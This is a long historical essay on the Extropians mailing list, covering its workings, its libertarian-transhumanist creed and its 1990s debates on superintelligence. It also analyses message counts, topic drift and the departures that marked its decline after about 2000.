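# The decline of the Extropians mailing list and where its debates about superintelligence went

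## The Extropians list and its debates about superintelligence in the 1990s

The Extropians list was an email list that ran from 1991 to 2003 under the Extropy Institute, a small non-profit in California. Its subscribers wrote about life extension, nanotechnology, space and politics. During the 1990s it was also one of the main places where people argued about superintelligence, meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Around 2000 the discussion began to lose focus, and over the next few years many experienced writers left. The institute closed in 2006, but the list, by then called extropy-chat, continued. Much of the argument about superintelligence carried on in smaller lists, on blogs and in research institutes.

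The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who posted to the list, thought it was perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, ahead of its conferences. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), he wrote that the quality of postings on such email lists varied, "putting it mildly", but that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in books or journals. Bostrom is hardly a neutral witness, but his admission that the quality varied suggests that his praise is not just nostalgia.

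### How the list worked

The Extropians list ran on Majordomo, a program that kept a file of subscribers and sent each of them a copy of every message emailed to the list's address. People joined or left by emailing Majordomo short commands, which the list's manager, McFadzean, explained to newcomers in *Re: META: Majordomo list commands* (1996). There was no website, so subscribers read the discussion in their inboxes.

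The welcome text sent to new subscribers survives in McFadzean's *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (1996). The list software altered each message so that replies went to the whole list by default, and replying privately meant typing in the person's address. Hasty retorts therefore took up every subscriber's time. The welcome text asked people to quote sparingly and to keep "me-too" messages to themselves.

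Readers couldn't vote messages up or down, and had only the sender's name and the subject line to help them tell a careful essay from a joke. The subject line was also the only thing that linked the messages in a conversation, and replies kept the old one with "Re:" in front even when the topic had changed. The list's rules, for example, are archived under "Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe" because somebody asked for them in that thread. McFadzean encouraged prefixes such as PHIL:, SCI: and CHAT: to help people sort their mail, and META: for messages about the list itself.

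This burden varied with the list's traffic. In one very quiet week, 21 people sent 24 messages, according to figures Wilson (1994) forwarded in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23 (fwd)*. The archive's index for August 2000, *Extropians By Subject*, covers 1,633 messages, more than fifty a day.

The rules also limited what people could argue about. The list was meant for exchanging new ideas, not "as a forum for debating the basics", and McFadzean warned that anyone who defended dying a natural death at sixty could expect refutation and then silence. This let subscribers discuss machine intelligence without first having to establish that such machines were possible, but it also gave the people most likely to find a flaw in the shared assumptions the least reason to stay. For disputes between subscribers, the list had a small private legal code, with the list administrator as judge and an adjudicator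 for appeals.

Burch (1998) wrote in *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures* that the list was for a long time private, limited to institute members and other paying subscribers, most of whom knew one another from elsewhere. Burch, a director of the institute, recalled that the fee ended and the list changed servers a little over three years earlier, which would be 1995. But Max More, the institute's president, announced a move to a new server in July 1996, so either the list moved twice or Burch was off by a year. Ending the fee opened the list to strangers, and Burch's 1998 rules were an attempt to govern the larger and less familiar crowd that resulted. In them, the institute declared that it owned the list and reserved the right to expel anyone, though it depended on volunteers to do so.

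More (1996), in *Re: is there an archive for the extropians?*, told a subscriber that no archive existed for the list's first five years and that the current one was a couple of weeks old. Accounts of the list before July 1996 therefore rely on memory and stray copies, such as the 1994 statistics, which survive because Wilson forwarded them to another list. Even the later messages were hard to find for years because the archive's site barred search engines. Wei Dai noted this in a comment on *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a LessWrong post on the early history of ideas about AI risk, and put up a copy that Google could index.

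### The Extropy Institute and what Extropians believed

The institute grew out of a magazine, *Extropy*. More, a philosopher who had come to California from Britain, and Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, published the first issue in 1988. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a sceptical portrait by an AI researcher who knew several Extropians, puts the print run at fifty copies. *Next Steps* (Extropy Institute, 2006), the letter that announced the institute's closure, dates its founding by More and Bell to 1990, but Bostrom's history gives 1992. The institute held five Extro conferences between 1994 and 2001, according to its *Conferences & Summits*. Its 1997 information sheet described the email list as its most popular service.

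Bell coined "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Extropianism was a variety of transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human biological limits. More posted its creed to the list in the week the archive opened. More (1996), in *The Extropian Principles*, gave five principles:

- boundless expansion, which included an unlimited lifespan;
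- self-transformation;
- dynamic optimism;
- intelligent technology;
- spontaneous order, the kind that arises in markets and in evolution without anyone planning it.

More treated optimism as a discipline as well as a forecast. Extropians were to acknowledge problems without letting them dominate their thinking, and to treat faith in progress as a vice, because people who expect to be rescued do nothing. On dangerous inventions, More allowed for "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", then immediately promised not to stifle progress. The creed therefore left a little room for worry about superintelligent machines, but a subscriber who made that worry central was going against its emphasis.

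Outsiders tended to notice the politics first. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, described the Extropians to readers of the British *Observer* as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" that wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. Members also argued about whether Extropians had to be libertarians. In October 1997 Bostrom suggested that Extropianism was roughly transhumanism plus anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets should replace the state altogether. Max More objected that the Principles had never included libertarianism as a defining idea, and Bostrom (1997), in *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, withdrew the remark and apologised.

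More was right only in the narrow sense that the 1996 Principles do not use the word as a test of membership. They still look forward to a world evolving away from democracy and towards power shared among "autonomous agents" in a market. The welcome text went further, quoting the subscriber Hal Finney's opinion that arguing on the list for the merits of government was a waste of everyone's time. Goertzel judged in 2000 that the vast majority of Extropians were radical libertarians. More later replaced "spontaneous order" with "open society", which is some evidence that he found the earlier term too political.

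### Who wrote there

More and the artist Natasha Vita-More, who became the institute's president, spoke for the movement. Robin Hanson was an economist on a health policy fellowship at Berkeley. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to give transhumanism a more academic footing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, younger than most of them, wrote about little except AI and by 2000 was a research fellow at the new Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. CryptoCoinsNews credits the list's more mathematical threads to cryptography experts including Finney and Wei Dai. Robert Bradbury designed "Matrioshka brains", computers that would be built in shells around a star to use all its energy, and Bostrom cited that work in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky were still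 debating the future of AI with one another in January 2026, at an event covered in Mindplex's *An extropian festival*.

### The arguments about superintelligence

The central idea in these debates was older than the list. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1993 the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. Extropians adopted Vinge's word "Singularity" for a period of very rapid change caused by greater-than-human intelligence.

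They disagreed most sharply about how fast AI would go from roughly human level to superintelligence, a passage known as takeoff. It might be over almost at once (a hard takeoff) or take decades. Yudkowsky argued for a hard takeoff, and Hanson doubted it. During the list's discussion of Vinge's singularity in September 1998, Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person there willing to defend "explosive growth". Yudkowsky (2000) remembered it much the same way in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, recalling that he had stood alone against "the legions of Hansonians".

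That message belongs to a thread about whether people could trust a machine's goals. In his first reply, on 5 September 2000, Yudkowsky argued that nobody can work out what a superintelligence would want by imagining themselves in its place, because human feelings about being used or cheated are products of evolution and a machine need not have them. Two days later he wrote that the danger lay in indifference, since the machine might see no particular difference between people and other matter and use people for "spare parts". Finney pointed out that any AI would first pass through less intelligent stages in which programmers had to direct it. Yudkowsky agreed, provided that none of the stages went by too quickly, so whether people could trust the machine came to depend on how fast it developed.

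Hanson asked what economics predicts. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) interpreted historical trends as pointing to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half, and asked what kind of technology could bring it sooner. A few months later, Hanson told the list about a growth model in which machines replace human labour instead of assisting it. In *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, growth could rise tenfold or more, while wages could fall as fast as computer prices.

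In 2001, at the end of the period, subscribers debated whether we already live in a computer simulation. Bostrom argued that at least one of three things is true: our species will very probably die out before it becomes "posthuman", posthuman civilisations almost never run simulations of their ancestors, or we are almost certainly in such a simulation ourselves. Subscribers were disputing a version of this argument by the spring. Nichols, in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, wanted to add a fourth option, that we are the original ancestors whom others will later simulate. When his paper on the argument was ready in December, Bostrom (2001), in *RE: New website: The Simulation Argument*, restated its conclusion in plain words for a subscriber who had asked for monosyllables.

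Some Extropians also hoped that humans would become superintelligent themselves rather than face superintelligence from outside. In his Principles, More looked forward to people "merging with our intelligent technology". The most discussed route was uploading, which meant scanning a brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons and running the result on a computer. Yudkowsky preferred what Goertzel's essay calls "seed AI", a modest program that would rewrite its own code and grow clever enough to solve the remaining problems itself. People who expected to merge with the machines had less reason to ask what goals the machines would have, which probably explains some of the misunderstandings in the threads on that subject.

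### Timeline

- 1988: More and Bell publish the first issue of *Extropy*.
- 1990: They found the Extropy Institute.
- 1991: The Extropians list begins. More (2001), in *Re: Diminishing degrees of separation*, credited its start to "Perry" (Perry Metzger), who posted prolifically for a time and then gave it up.
- July 1996: The public archive opens.
- 1998 to 2000: Members start the first splinter lists, smaller lists for one of the large list's subjects. Among them are Wei Dai's everything-list, where Bostrom (2001), in *The Simulation Argument*, also announced the simulation paper, and SL4, Yudkowsky's moderated list on superintelligence, which dates from 2000.
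- 2003: The list moves to a new system and becomes extropy-chat.
- 2006: The institute's board votes unanimously to close it. In November the blog Overcoming Bias opens, with Hanson and Yudkowsky among its writers. Their exchange there about the speed of takeoff later became a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).
- 2009: Yudkowsky's writing moves to a new community blog, LessWrong.

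## What declined, and when: message counts, topics and writers

Subscribers who said the Extropians list was in decline might mean that it had fewer messages, that a smaller share of them were about Extropian subjects, or that experienced writers had stopped posting. These changes happened at different times. Traffic was near its peak in 2001, when subscribers wrote the most detailed complaints, and halved only later. The share of messages about Extropian subjects had probably dropped by 2001, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Experienced writers had been leaving since at least 1994.

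### The fall of 1994

The list had already collapsed once. For most of 1993 it was busier than Cypherpunks, a large and argumentative list about cryptography and privacy, according to Tim May's *Noise and the Nature of Mailing Lists* (1996). May, who had been a very active contributor to the Extropians list, recalled that late in 1993 people there began to worry about "noise", meaning messages that weren't worth reading. By early 1994 both he and Perry Metzger, whom More credits with starting the list, had left.

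That June, Wilson forwarded the list's weekly statistics to Cypherpunks, joking to May about how quiet the Extropians had become without him. They showed 24 messages from 21 people. The heading gives the dates as 23 May to 3 June, but the averages are calculated over seven days and the chart covers a single week, so the rate was either two messages a day or a little over three. Nobody posted more than twice, and nearly a fifth of the text came from one message by Max More.

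May, who had been gone for two years, had heard by January 1996 that the list was down to less than one message a day. If this secondhand report was even roughly right, the list recovered remarkably fast, since it was carrying about thirty messages a day by the end of July. The recovery would be easier to explain if the subscription fee ended with the move to a new server in 1996, rather than in 1995 as Burch remembered.

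May thought silence was worse for a list than noise, because readers can filter a busy list, but one that has fallen below "critical mass" is very hard to revive. His example, the Extropians list, did revive, and subscribers went back to complaining that there was too much to read.

Those complaints were nearly as old as the list. On Christmas Eve 1996, Sullivan looked through a megabyte of unread mail from three years earlier and found that one of the subjects was the decline and fall of the Extropians list (*META: Ye Olde Liste, Subject Headers*, 1996). No public archive covers those years, but More reassured Yudkowsky that he had kept practically every message since the beginning (*Re: Nextropians*, 1999), so it may still be possible to count them.

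### How many messages there were

From July 1996 the archive numbered messages in sequence, so the difference between two numbers gives a rough count of the messages sent between two dates. The Extropian Principles, which More posted on 25 July 1996, are number 5, and Sullivan's Christmas Eve message is number 4620. That makes 4,615 messages in 152 days, or about thirty a day.

Any message can serve as a marker because the messages are numbered. Message 53451 is *Deep Anarchy List*, in which Mann (2000) proposed a new list for anarchists. Message 82127 is *RE: META: To my fellow Extropians*, in which Marlow (2001) joined an argument about the list's quality, and message 115179 is *#Extropy Chat*, in which Astralos (2002) advertised an online meeting. The last three rows of the table apply the same method to extropy-chat, which began its own numbering.

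| Period | First and last number | Messages a day |
|---|---|---|
| 25 July to 24 December 1996 | 5 to 4620 | 30 |
| to 29 May 1998 | 4620 to 24298 | 38 |
| to 16 June 1999 | 24298 to 39385 | 39 |
| to 24 February 2000 | 39385 to 53451 | 56 |
| to 26 April 2001 | 53451 to 82127 | 67 |
| to 6 October 2001 | 82127 to 93682 | 71 |
| to 8 February 2002 | 93682 to 101383 | 62 |
| to 3 June 2002 | 101383 to 107251 | 51 |
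| to 25 October 2002 | 107251 to 115179 | 55 |
| *extropy-chat:* 3 November 2003 to 3 May 2006 | 248 to 26625 | 29 |
| to 6 August 2009 | 26625 to 52549 | 22 |
| to 21 February 2017 | 52549 to 91782 | 14 |

Traffic more than doubled between 1996 and 2001, then fell by about a quarter. Even at its lowest in 2002, the list was busier than it had been in 1998. These averages hide large swings. In *Singularity Point at Burning Man 2001*, posted on 21 August 2001, Snow (2001) invited subscribers to a daily "Singularity Salon" at a desert festival. From then until 6 October, a period that includes the September 11 attacks, the list received about eighty messages a day.

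All of this assumes that the numbers have no gaps or duplicates. In April 2002 McFadzean, in *ANNOUNCE: ExI BBS*, described the archive on the institute's new web forum as complete from July 1996, which supports this assumption but comes from the person who built it.

August 2000 allows a better test, because *Extropians By Subject* gives a separate total of 1,633 messages for that month. Naam's *RE: Burning Man* (2000), from 26 July, is number 65020, and den Otter's *Re: Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again* (2000), from 29 August, is number 66735. The difference works out to fifty messages a day, against 53 in the index. Adjusting for the days at either end of the month brings the estimate to about 1,600, within two per cent of the index's total. The index has errors too. Its first message is dated 1996 and its last 2036, presumably because some subscribers had set their computer clocks wrongly.

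In May 2002 a subscriber also counted the messages in the archive's monthly files. Shiobara (2002), in *Re: META: List Overposting*, found about 1,600 in November 2001, 2,000 in December, 2,100 in January and 1,550 in February, but misdated the first two months to 2002. These counts average 60 messages a day, close to the 62 in the table.

He also noticed that the archive was missing March and everything after it. Someone had restored at least part of this by November. *Re: EXTROPY: New Organization* (Butler, 2002), a reply to an April Fool's joke, is message number 103662. If Shiobara's counts are right, that number leaves only about 48 messages a day for March and the rest of October together. Either March was quiet or a few hundred messages are still missing. If they are missing, the dip to 51 a day is partly an artefact of the incomplete archive.

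Shiobara didn't think the traffic was a problem. He belonged to another list, which he wouldn't name, that had no moderation and also averaged about sixty messages a day in 2001. He read nearly all of it and thought it was doing well. One reader's experience doesn't prove much, but it is a reason not to treat sixty messages a day as a sign of decline in itself.

There appear to be no published monthly counts for extropy-chat, so this estimate uses the list's running message numbers. *The Nanogirl News* (Miller 2003), a digest of nanotechnology stories, is message 248. *ANNOUNCE: Extropy Institute's Future* (Vita-More 2006), the notice to subscribers that the institute was closing, is message 26625. Between the two, the list averaged 29 messages a day, roughly half the rate of late 2002. There are no figures for the year before Miller's digest, so the drop may have been sudden or gradual.

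Afterwards the decline was certainly gradual. The later evidence comes from jameschoate (2009), in *Curves on a graph*, and Allsop (2017), in *Theoretical Breakthrough?*. Allsop thanked his fellow subscribers for their patience in a long argument about whether computers can feel. By then the list averaged fourteen messages a day, which was quiet but still much busier than in Wilson's 1994 figures.

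### Atkins's subject lines

In April 2001 Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, lost patience with what one of his favourite lists had become. He explained why in *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians* (Atkins, 2001) by listing 26 subject lines from 1996 beside 26 from recent months. The older ones included "Ideas: The Singularity", "The Great Filter", "Controlling AI" and "Strange Matter as Planetary Warfare". The newer ones included "Gun Control & Crime", "Re: Fluoridation?", "Dead Chickens: The Cluck Stops Here" and "funny, not related to anything".

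He concluded that subscribers now spent their time chatting about the headlines and did very little critical thinking about the future, though he added that there were still plenty of good threads.

The contrast is striking, but Atkins chose the lines himself. He said he took the 1996 ones at random from roughly the first fifth of that year's posts. The archive opened in late July, so those posts cover about its first month, just after More had reminded everyone of the Extropian Principles. Four of the 26 lines, including "Controlling AI" and "The SI That Ate Chicago" (SI being superintelligence), come from a single conversation that began as "Thinking about the future...". Much of the evidence here that people talked about AI in 1996 therefore comes from one good argument.

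In August 1996 Eugene Leitl was already complaining about how little the list discussed technology, and he thought it noisier than a rival list on transhumanism. In *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, More replied that the Extropians list had a better signal-to-noise ratio and far fewer nasty fights.

The list's earlier mail also covered a mix of topics. The messages from 1993 that Sullivan skimmed included the question of whether "Jupiter Brains", computers the size of planets, would "consider us lunch", but also discussed a killing in the news, the Hubble telescope, early retirement and people's memories of their first computers. Sullivan also remembered recipes from around that time, and thought them more practical than most threads before or since.

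Atkins's selection from 2001 is just as open to question, since at least two threads from early that year are not among the 26. In February, subscribers discussed a long essay on the Singularity by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which Molloy (2001), in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, pasted in full in case it disappeared from the web. In March, Clements (2001), in *Re: Emulation vs. Simulation*, argued that he was himself a zombie, in the philosopher's sense of someone who behaves normally but has no conscious experience.

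The index for August 2000 lists every subject line for the month and has examples for both of Atkins's columns. A selection from it could make that summer look like a golden age ("How to build a Mind", "First step toward uploading?", "Paths to nanotech", "Do we differ more on values or facts?") or make the list look beyond saving ("dem dang otters", "truck tech", "the Root Beer Challenge", "Bootlegging grannies latest copyright battle").

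Subject lines are also a poor guide to what people wrote beneath them. The thread "Dystopian Fearmongers Strike Again", for example, contained an argument about superintelligence. In it, den Otter defended his slogan that the Singularity would spare "no flesh", which he said could mean either human extinction or an escape from biology through uploading. Another subscriber had told him that he was wrong and that they had "already run those debates".

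A list of titles also doesn't show how many messages each thread had. Atkins followed the list closely and may well have been right that the balance had shifted, but his examples only illustrate that opinion and can't measure how large the shift was. His complaint also came during a lull. In a second archive, which has separate numbering, the rate was about 86 messages a day from New Year to late February 2001, but only 53 in the five weeks before he wrote in April, so volume alone can't have prompted his complaint.

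### Sandberg's count

Anders Sandberg tried something more systematic six months later. On 5 October 2001 he stayed off the list for a day, so as not to affect the result, and sorted every post by its relevance to Extropianism or transhumanism. He reported the outcome in Sandberg (2001), *META: List Focus*. Of 117 posts:

- 9 were clearly extropian, in that they expressed ideas and values consistent with the Principles;
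- 22 were somewhat related;
- 83 were neither.

The middle group was broad and included scientific news, the economics of a changing world, social exchanges between transhumanists and treatments for motion sickness. The 83 posts dealt mainly with politics, terrorism, religion, semantics and technical details, with a lot of banter. It bothered Sandberg that nearly all the political posts expressed views he could have read on any other list, and that nobody was applying Extropian ideas to the events they were arguing about.

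His arithmetic is slightly off. The groups add up to 114 posts, three short of the total, and he gave the last group as 70.1 per cent, which would be 82 posts, not 83. These errors don't matter much, because even if all three missing posts had been clearly extropian, that group would still have been only a tenth of the total.

Sandberg's total of 117 messages in one day is harder to reconcile with the archive. Burch (2001), *Re: 'exi-liberty' list created*, sent on the evening of 4 October, is number 93561, and Sandberg's report, sent 33 hours later, is number 93682. If 117 of those 121 messages had arrived on one day, only four would have arrived in the other nine hours. Sandberg was in Sweden, where 5 October began about three hours before Burch wrote, which probably accounts for some of the difference. He may also have received duplicates, or the archive may have missed some posts. Both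 his figure and the running numbers still indicate that these were very busy days.

The choice of day is a more serious weakness. It fell less than four weeks after September 11, when people on most lists must have been writing about terrorism, and Sandberg acknowledged that this might have skewed the result. Sandberg himself, a prolific writer who tended to stay on topic, posted nothing that day. Bradbury (2001), in *Re: META: List Focus*, pointed out that the day had been his birthday, so some of the noise was people congratulating him. Sandberg also worked alone, so nobody checked how he classified the messages. He suggested that others repeat the experiment on the archives, which would have dealt with most of these objections.

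Sandberg's count is still much better evidence than Atkins's account, because Sandberg counted everything he received. September 11 can't explain the whole result, since Atkins had described the same drift in April.

But a small share of a busy list can still be a fair number of messages. Sandberg's first two groups come to 31 posts, about as many as the whole list received on an average day in late 1996. The day he counted was unusually busy, but at the average rate for that spring and summer, the same shares would still give about nineteen relevant posts a day. Nearly two-thirds of the messages in 1996 would have had to be relevant to match that, and without a similar count for that year, it is impossible to tell whether they were. It is quite possible that the amount of writing on Extropian subjects never fell, while the writing on other subjects grew.

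Sandberg saw it much the same way. He described a small Extropians list inside a big, noisy forum, and compared its problem to that of lists too small to sustain themselves. A subscriber now had to open an average of thirteen messages to find one that was clearly extropian. Replies went to the most common kinds of message, so the serious discussions never got going.

He also worried about where the good posts came from. Many of the most extropian ones were copies of material published elsewhere, and one that he would gladly have put in the top group was by Jaron Lanier, one of the movement's main critics. If the nine posts included several of these copies, the list produced even fewer new ideas of its own than his figures suggest.

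### Who was still writing

The evidence about experienced writers is mostly what a few of them said about themselves. The one relevant number seems to conflict with their accounts. In *Re: META: List Overposting*, Russell (2002), who had administered the list since October 2000, estimated that about thirty different people now posted on any given day, up from as few as five on some days in the past. At that spring's rate, each was posting fewer than two messages a day on average. Russell was defending a daily limit on posts that he enforced, so he had a reason to see an improvement. Even if he was right, his estimate doesn't distinguish newcomers from veterans.

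Some veterans had left entirely. May and Metzger went in 1994, and by the end of 1996 Sullivan already missed "many other names" from the early days. Others kept some contact with the list. Bradbury wrote in October 2001 that he had given up on it as a mailing list a year or more before, though he still browsed the archives. He would resubscribe briefly when a subject interested him enough, such as whether we are living in a simulation. Friends he recommended the list to tended to join and quickly leave.

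Writers who stayed on the list didn't necessarily write about Extropian subjects. Even Burch, who had drawn up the list's rules, asked in a thread about a new list for libertarians whether the others were certified to scuba dive. That message helps to date Sandberg's sample, and Sandberg would presumably have put it with the 83. Any count of experienced writers would still have included Burch.

It's also unclear where a dissatisfied subscriber could have found a better list. Marlow had privately asked several people about more focused transhumanist lists, and they told him this one was the best. He was replying to Goertzel, who had said that a core group could rescue a list by starting excellent threads, keeping them going and ignoring the chatter. Goertzel was well qualified to join such a group but declined for the moment, saying he was going to do "some more actual work instead".

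## Why experienced writers left and why repairs did not bring them back

Like Goertzel, most of the experienced writers who explained why they had gone quiet said they had too much work. Several added that the list was no longer worth the time it took. It is hard to tell how much each reason mattered, since busy people do find time for things they enjoy.

James Rogers, a longtime subscriber who by 2002 was working at a start-up, gave the fullest account in *Past Extropians* (2002). He wrote that almost none of the "Old Guard Extropian Scholars" were still active. When he joined, a core of regular writers kept steering discussions towards Extropian subjects, which had helped him a great deal as a beginner. The core writers of 2002 were more interested in side issues. New subscribers therefore saw little that they couldn't get from any other list, which Rogers thought probably hurt membership,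 and the drift reinforced itself.

Other subscribers' messages fill in the beginning of this story. Together they suggest a cycle:

1. Anyone can join, traffic grows, and keeping up takes longer.
2. People with little time to spare stop reading.
3. Those who remain write more about news and politics.
4. Newcomers see little of the original subject, and either leave or join in with what they find.
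5. More specialists decide that the list isn't worth their time.

The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

### Too much to read

The easiest reason to document is the time it took to read the list. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross (2002), in *Re: META: List Overposting*, complained that he could look at the list only every few days, and that by then hundreds of messages had piled up and he had lost track of the threads. At that spring's rate, three or four days would have brought between 150 and 200 messages, so "hundreds" was only a slight exaggeration. He filtered the list into a separate mailbox because he needed his main one for work. Two days earlier, in the same thread, Vita-More had pointed out that most Extropians were working professionals and that many had families. The specialists the list most needed probably had the least time to sort through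 it.

Some of them followed the list without receiving all its emails. Bradbury gave up the emails and browsed the archive instead, blaming the number of messages he had to delete. Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, asked in February 2000 whether there was a filtered version without the "area 51 debutantes", meaning enthusiasts for the American base that features in stories about captured aliens (Assange 2000). By November he was reading a private selection made by someone he called Damian. In *Approval Procedure*, Assange (2000) said that he had given up on the full list long ago. Readers like these were much less likely to start good threads, though they could still see them.

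Open membership explains the departures less well than heavy traffic does. In June 1999 Shaun Russell, who later administered the list, complained that many people who had joined within the past year thought it acceptable to rant about their "half-baked opinions". Russell dated the decline to the previous year or two. But May and Metzger left when the list was still private and already very busy. Tom Bell, the institute's co-founder, told subscribers in 1999, under his old pen name, that the list had suffered from argumentative and badly informed members even in the early 1990s. The institute expelled at least one of them, who apparently came back under several pseudonyms.

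### Too busy, or finished with it

Some writers would probably have stopped posting however good the list was. When a subscriber asked in June 1999 where the well-known names had gone, More replied that he was working about eighty hours a week and had hardly read a book in months. Metzger was running a business. More asked whether anyone really expected the same people to keep posting for seven years.

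Burch thought these absences were good news. He wrote that week that many early members were still close to the institute, but that projects in the fields they used to discuss had become more than full-time jobs. He mentioned one person, at least as closely associated with transhumanism as More was, who no longer opened his own email. Burch considered calling the list a "seed pod" whose time had passed, but preferred to think of it as an incubator that would keep producing new pioneers.

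Rogers had a similar but less flattering explanation. He described the list as a course in Extropian thought that has far less to offer people once they "graduate". He knew many former subscribers in person, and most were leading ordinary lives, more ordinary than when they were on the list. A few were doing interesting things. One of them, who now shared an office with Rogers, had appeared on a newspaper's cover in 1995 under the headline "Freeze Your Head".

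Graduation needn't harm a list if new people arrive and learn enough to take over. Burch's incubator depended on newcomers doing so. Rogers complained that this had stopped happening because the older writers who used to draw newcomers into the subject had left.

A month after that diagnosis, Rogers left too. In his farewell of 3 June 2002, he said that two business ventures were taking up most of his time and that the list no longer engaged him intellectually. He conceded that this might be "old-timer's syndrome", but said that anyone could see from the archives that the list's character had changed. He thanked the other subscribers warmly and credited one of them, Lee Daniel Crocker, with reversing his opinion of the death penalty. In May he had remarked that the volume of email didn't bother him, so his case is no evidence that the number of messages drove people away, though it is good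 evidence that the choice of subjects did.

In June 1999, a subscriber using the name Heywood Floyd wondered whether the famous members were now writing to one another privately while everyone else made fools of themselves in public. The theory struck More as paranoia or troublemaking. A subscriber who called himself Reason offered a milder version in October 2001, writing that the Extropians list had long since become a social list and that "those who get things done tend to use other lists". He thought social lists were useful for holding a community together.

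### What newcomers saw

There is much less evidence that newcomers saw little of the original subject and drifted away. Bradbury blamed the noise for driving off the friends he had recommended the list to. In August 1999 another subscriber asked to be removed because people strayed too far from the list's theme and seemed to "jabber" about anything. Russell agreed about the jabbering but said there were quite a few other lists on future-related topics.

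In July 2001 a self-described "green" subscriber who signed as L B copied the Extropian Principles from the institute's website to the list and asked what they meant to everyone now. L B had apparently been unable to tell from the discussion (L B, 2001, *The Extropian Religious War*). This illustrates Rogers's point, but L B was only one subscriber, and nobody seems to have published figures for how many people joined and left.

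The order of events is also less clear than the cycle implies. Rogers dated the disappearance of the older writers to "the last couple years", meaning about 2000 or later. But political arguments were already so frequent in June 1999 that the institute banned one of them. The political threads may have driven the specialists out, or they may have become more conspicuous once the specialists had gone. Sandberg's count and Atkins's subject lines both date from 2001 and don't show which came first.

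### Quarrels

Personal conflict could have driven people away even from a list with little traffic and a clear subject. In August 2001, Sandberg argued that it affected quiet lists more than the Extropians list. On the Extropians list, people who could stand a mixture of noise, strong words and good posts would stay, while those who got too upset would leave, with or without good reason. Those who remained would be hard to shock, so another argument about guns or racism was just a temporary surge. On a polite list where people rarely disagreed, a single bad argument could make key members leave and kill the list. The first serious flamewar on omega, a Swedish transhumanist list, had practically broken it.

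If Sandberg was right, the Extropians list survived its quarrels because the people who couldn't bear them had already left. Their departures would be hard to trace, because the archive has no record of people who unsubscribed in disgust without saying anything.

Arguments about guns caused the most trouble. At the end of May 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that he had been deleting the whole gun thread unread. He proposed banning guns and politics, except for brief announcements of bad laws, arguing that Extropianism was about "ultratechnology" whether or not the Principles said so. On 10 June Burch announced that guns would be off-topic for two weeks, starting on the 12th, and that anyone who raised them would lose their subscription for three months. Within three days a subscriber invited others to comment on gun rights for convicted criminals. Harvey Newstrom quoted the ruling and said he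 would miss the subscriber's interesting posts until September.

Burch took several days to decide on a punishment. On 18 June he explained that he and More could do what they liked with the institute's property, but that if they acted arbitrarily, people would leave and the institute would lose influence. He therefore wanted to consider what offenders had known and intended, and he had to fit this around an unusually busy week at work. Newstrom thought he was turning simple moderation into a courtroom drama. The quarrels resumed anyway. The index for August 2000 includes a thread called "gun issue trolling", as well as "Kosovo War Revisited" and a dispute about tolerance that had spread to Scientology.

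Discussion of religion and mysticism raised the question of what the list was for. In November 2000 More ruled out astrology and numerology but defended some discussion of mysticism, because the word could cover useful practices such as meditation. In *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*, More (2000) called Yudkowsky's idea of the list's proper subjects "overly narrow". He said he would like to read more about practical matters, and had recently contributed some suggestions about exercise. Yudkowsky, the list's most persistent writer on superintelligence, and More, the institute's president, therefore disagreed about what counted as noise, which would have made strict moderation difficult even with plenty of moderators.

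The clearest evidence about race is a recollection by Mike Linksvayer, a subscriber. In a December 2001 thread called "One humanity, all in the same boat", he recalled that in the list's early years people treated race, sex and sexual orientation as baggage that everyone should throw off as soon as possible. He evidently thought that some subscribers no longer saw them that way.

The exchange that produced Atkins's subject lines was probably the bitterest between old and new members. He had invited the few real Extropians left to spend some weeks educating the "newbies, trolls, and gibbering incompetents" who had made the list almost unusable. Neal Blaikie asked what Atkins felt threatened by, and suggested that he start his own list and make people take a test or swear an oath. Atkins replied that he felt anger mixed with disgust. He also worried that journalists drawn by the institute's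 upcoming conference might look at the list and find a mess.

That November Jeff Davis complained that the institute's reputation was suffering because nobody enforced minimum standards of courtesy. Burch's 1998 rules had prohibited flamewars. In *List Rules Part 1*, Russell (2001) admitted that there had been personal attacks in the previous few days, but said that nobody had complained to him directly and that he saw no need to intervene. He trusted that "a spontaneous order of sorts" would resolve the problem, as it had before.

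No departure with a stated reason can be tied to one of these quarrels. Rogers mentioned no dispute when he left, and Bradbury blamed noise. May said only that he and Metzger had left "for our own reasons" and that he had good reasons for not telling the long story behind it, so a quarrel may have been involved. Yudkowsky had as many public disagreements about the list as anyone, but he was still there in May 2002, when he set up an "unauthorized" monthly live chat for subscribers because nobody else had done it (Yudkowsky (2002), *CHAT*).

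### Two dissenters

Mike Lorrey agreed that the list had changed but denied that it had declined. In *Re: META: To my fellow Extropians*, Lorrey (2001) told Atkins that many of the subjects from 1996 had since become mainstream news or got stuck in politics. He said that he and several others were deliberately concentrating on activism because opponents of technology were a huge threat to everything the list had been discussing. He wrote that dreaming about the future was useless "when you are living in a concentration camp".

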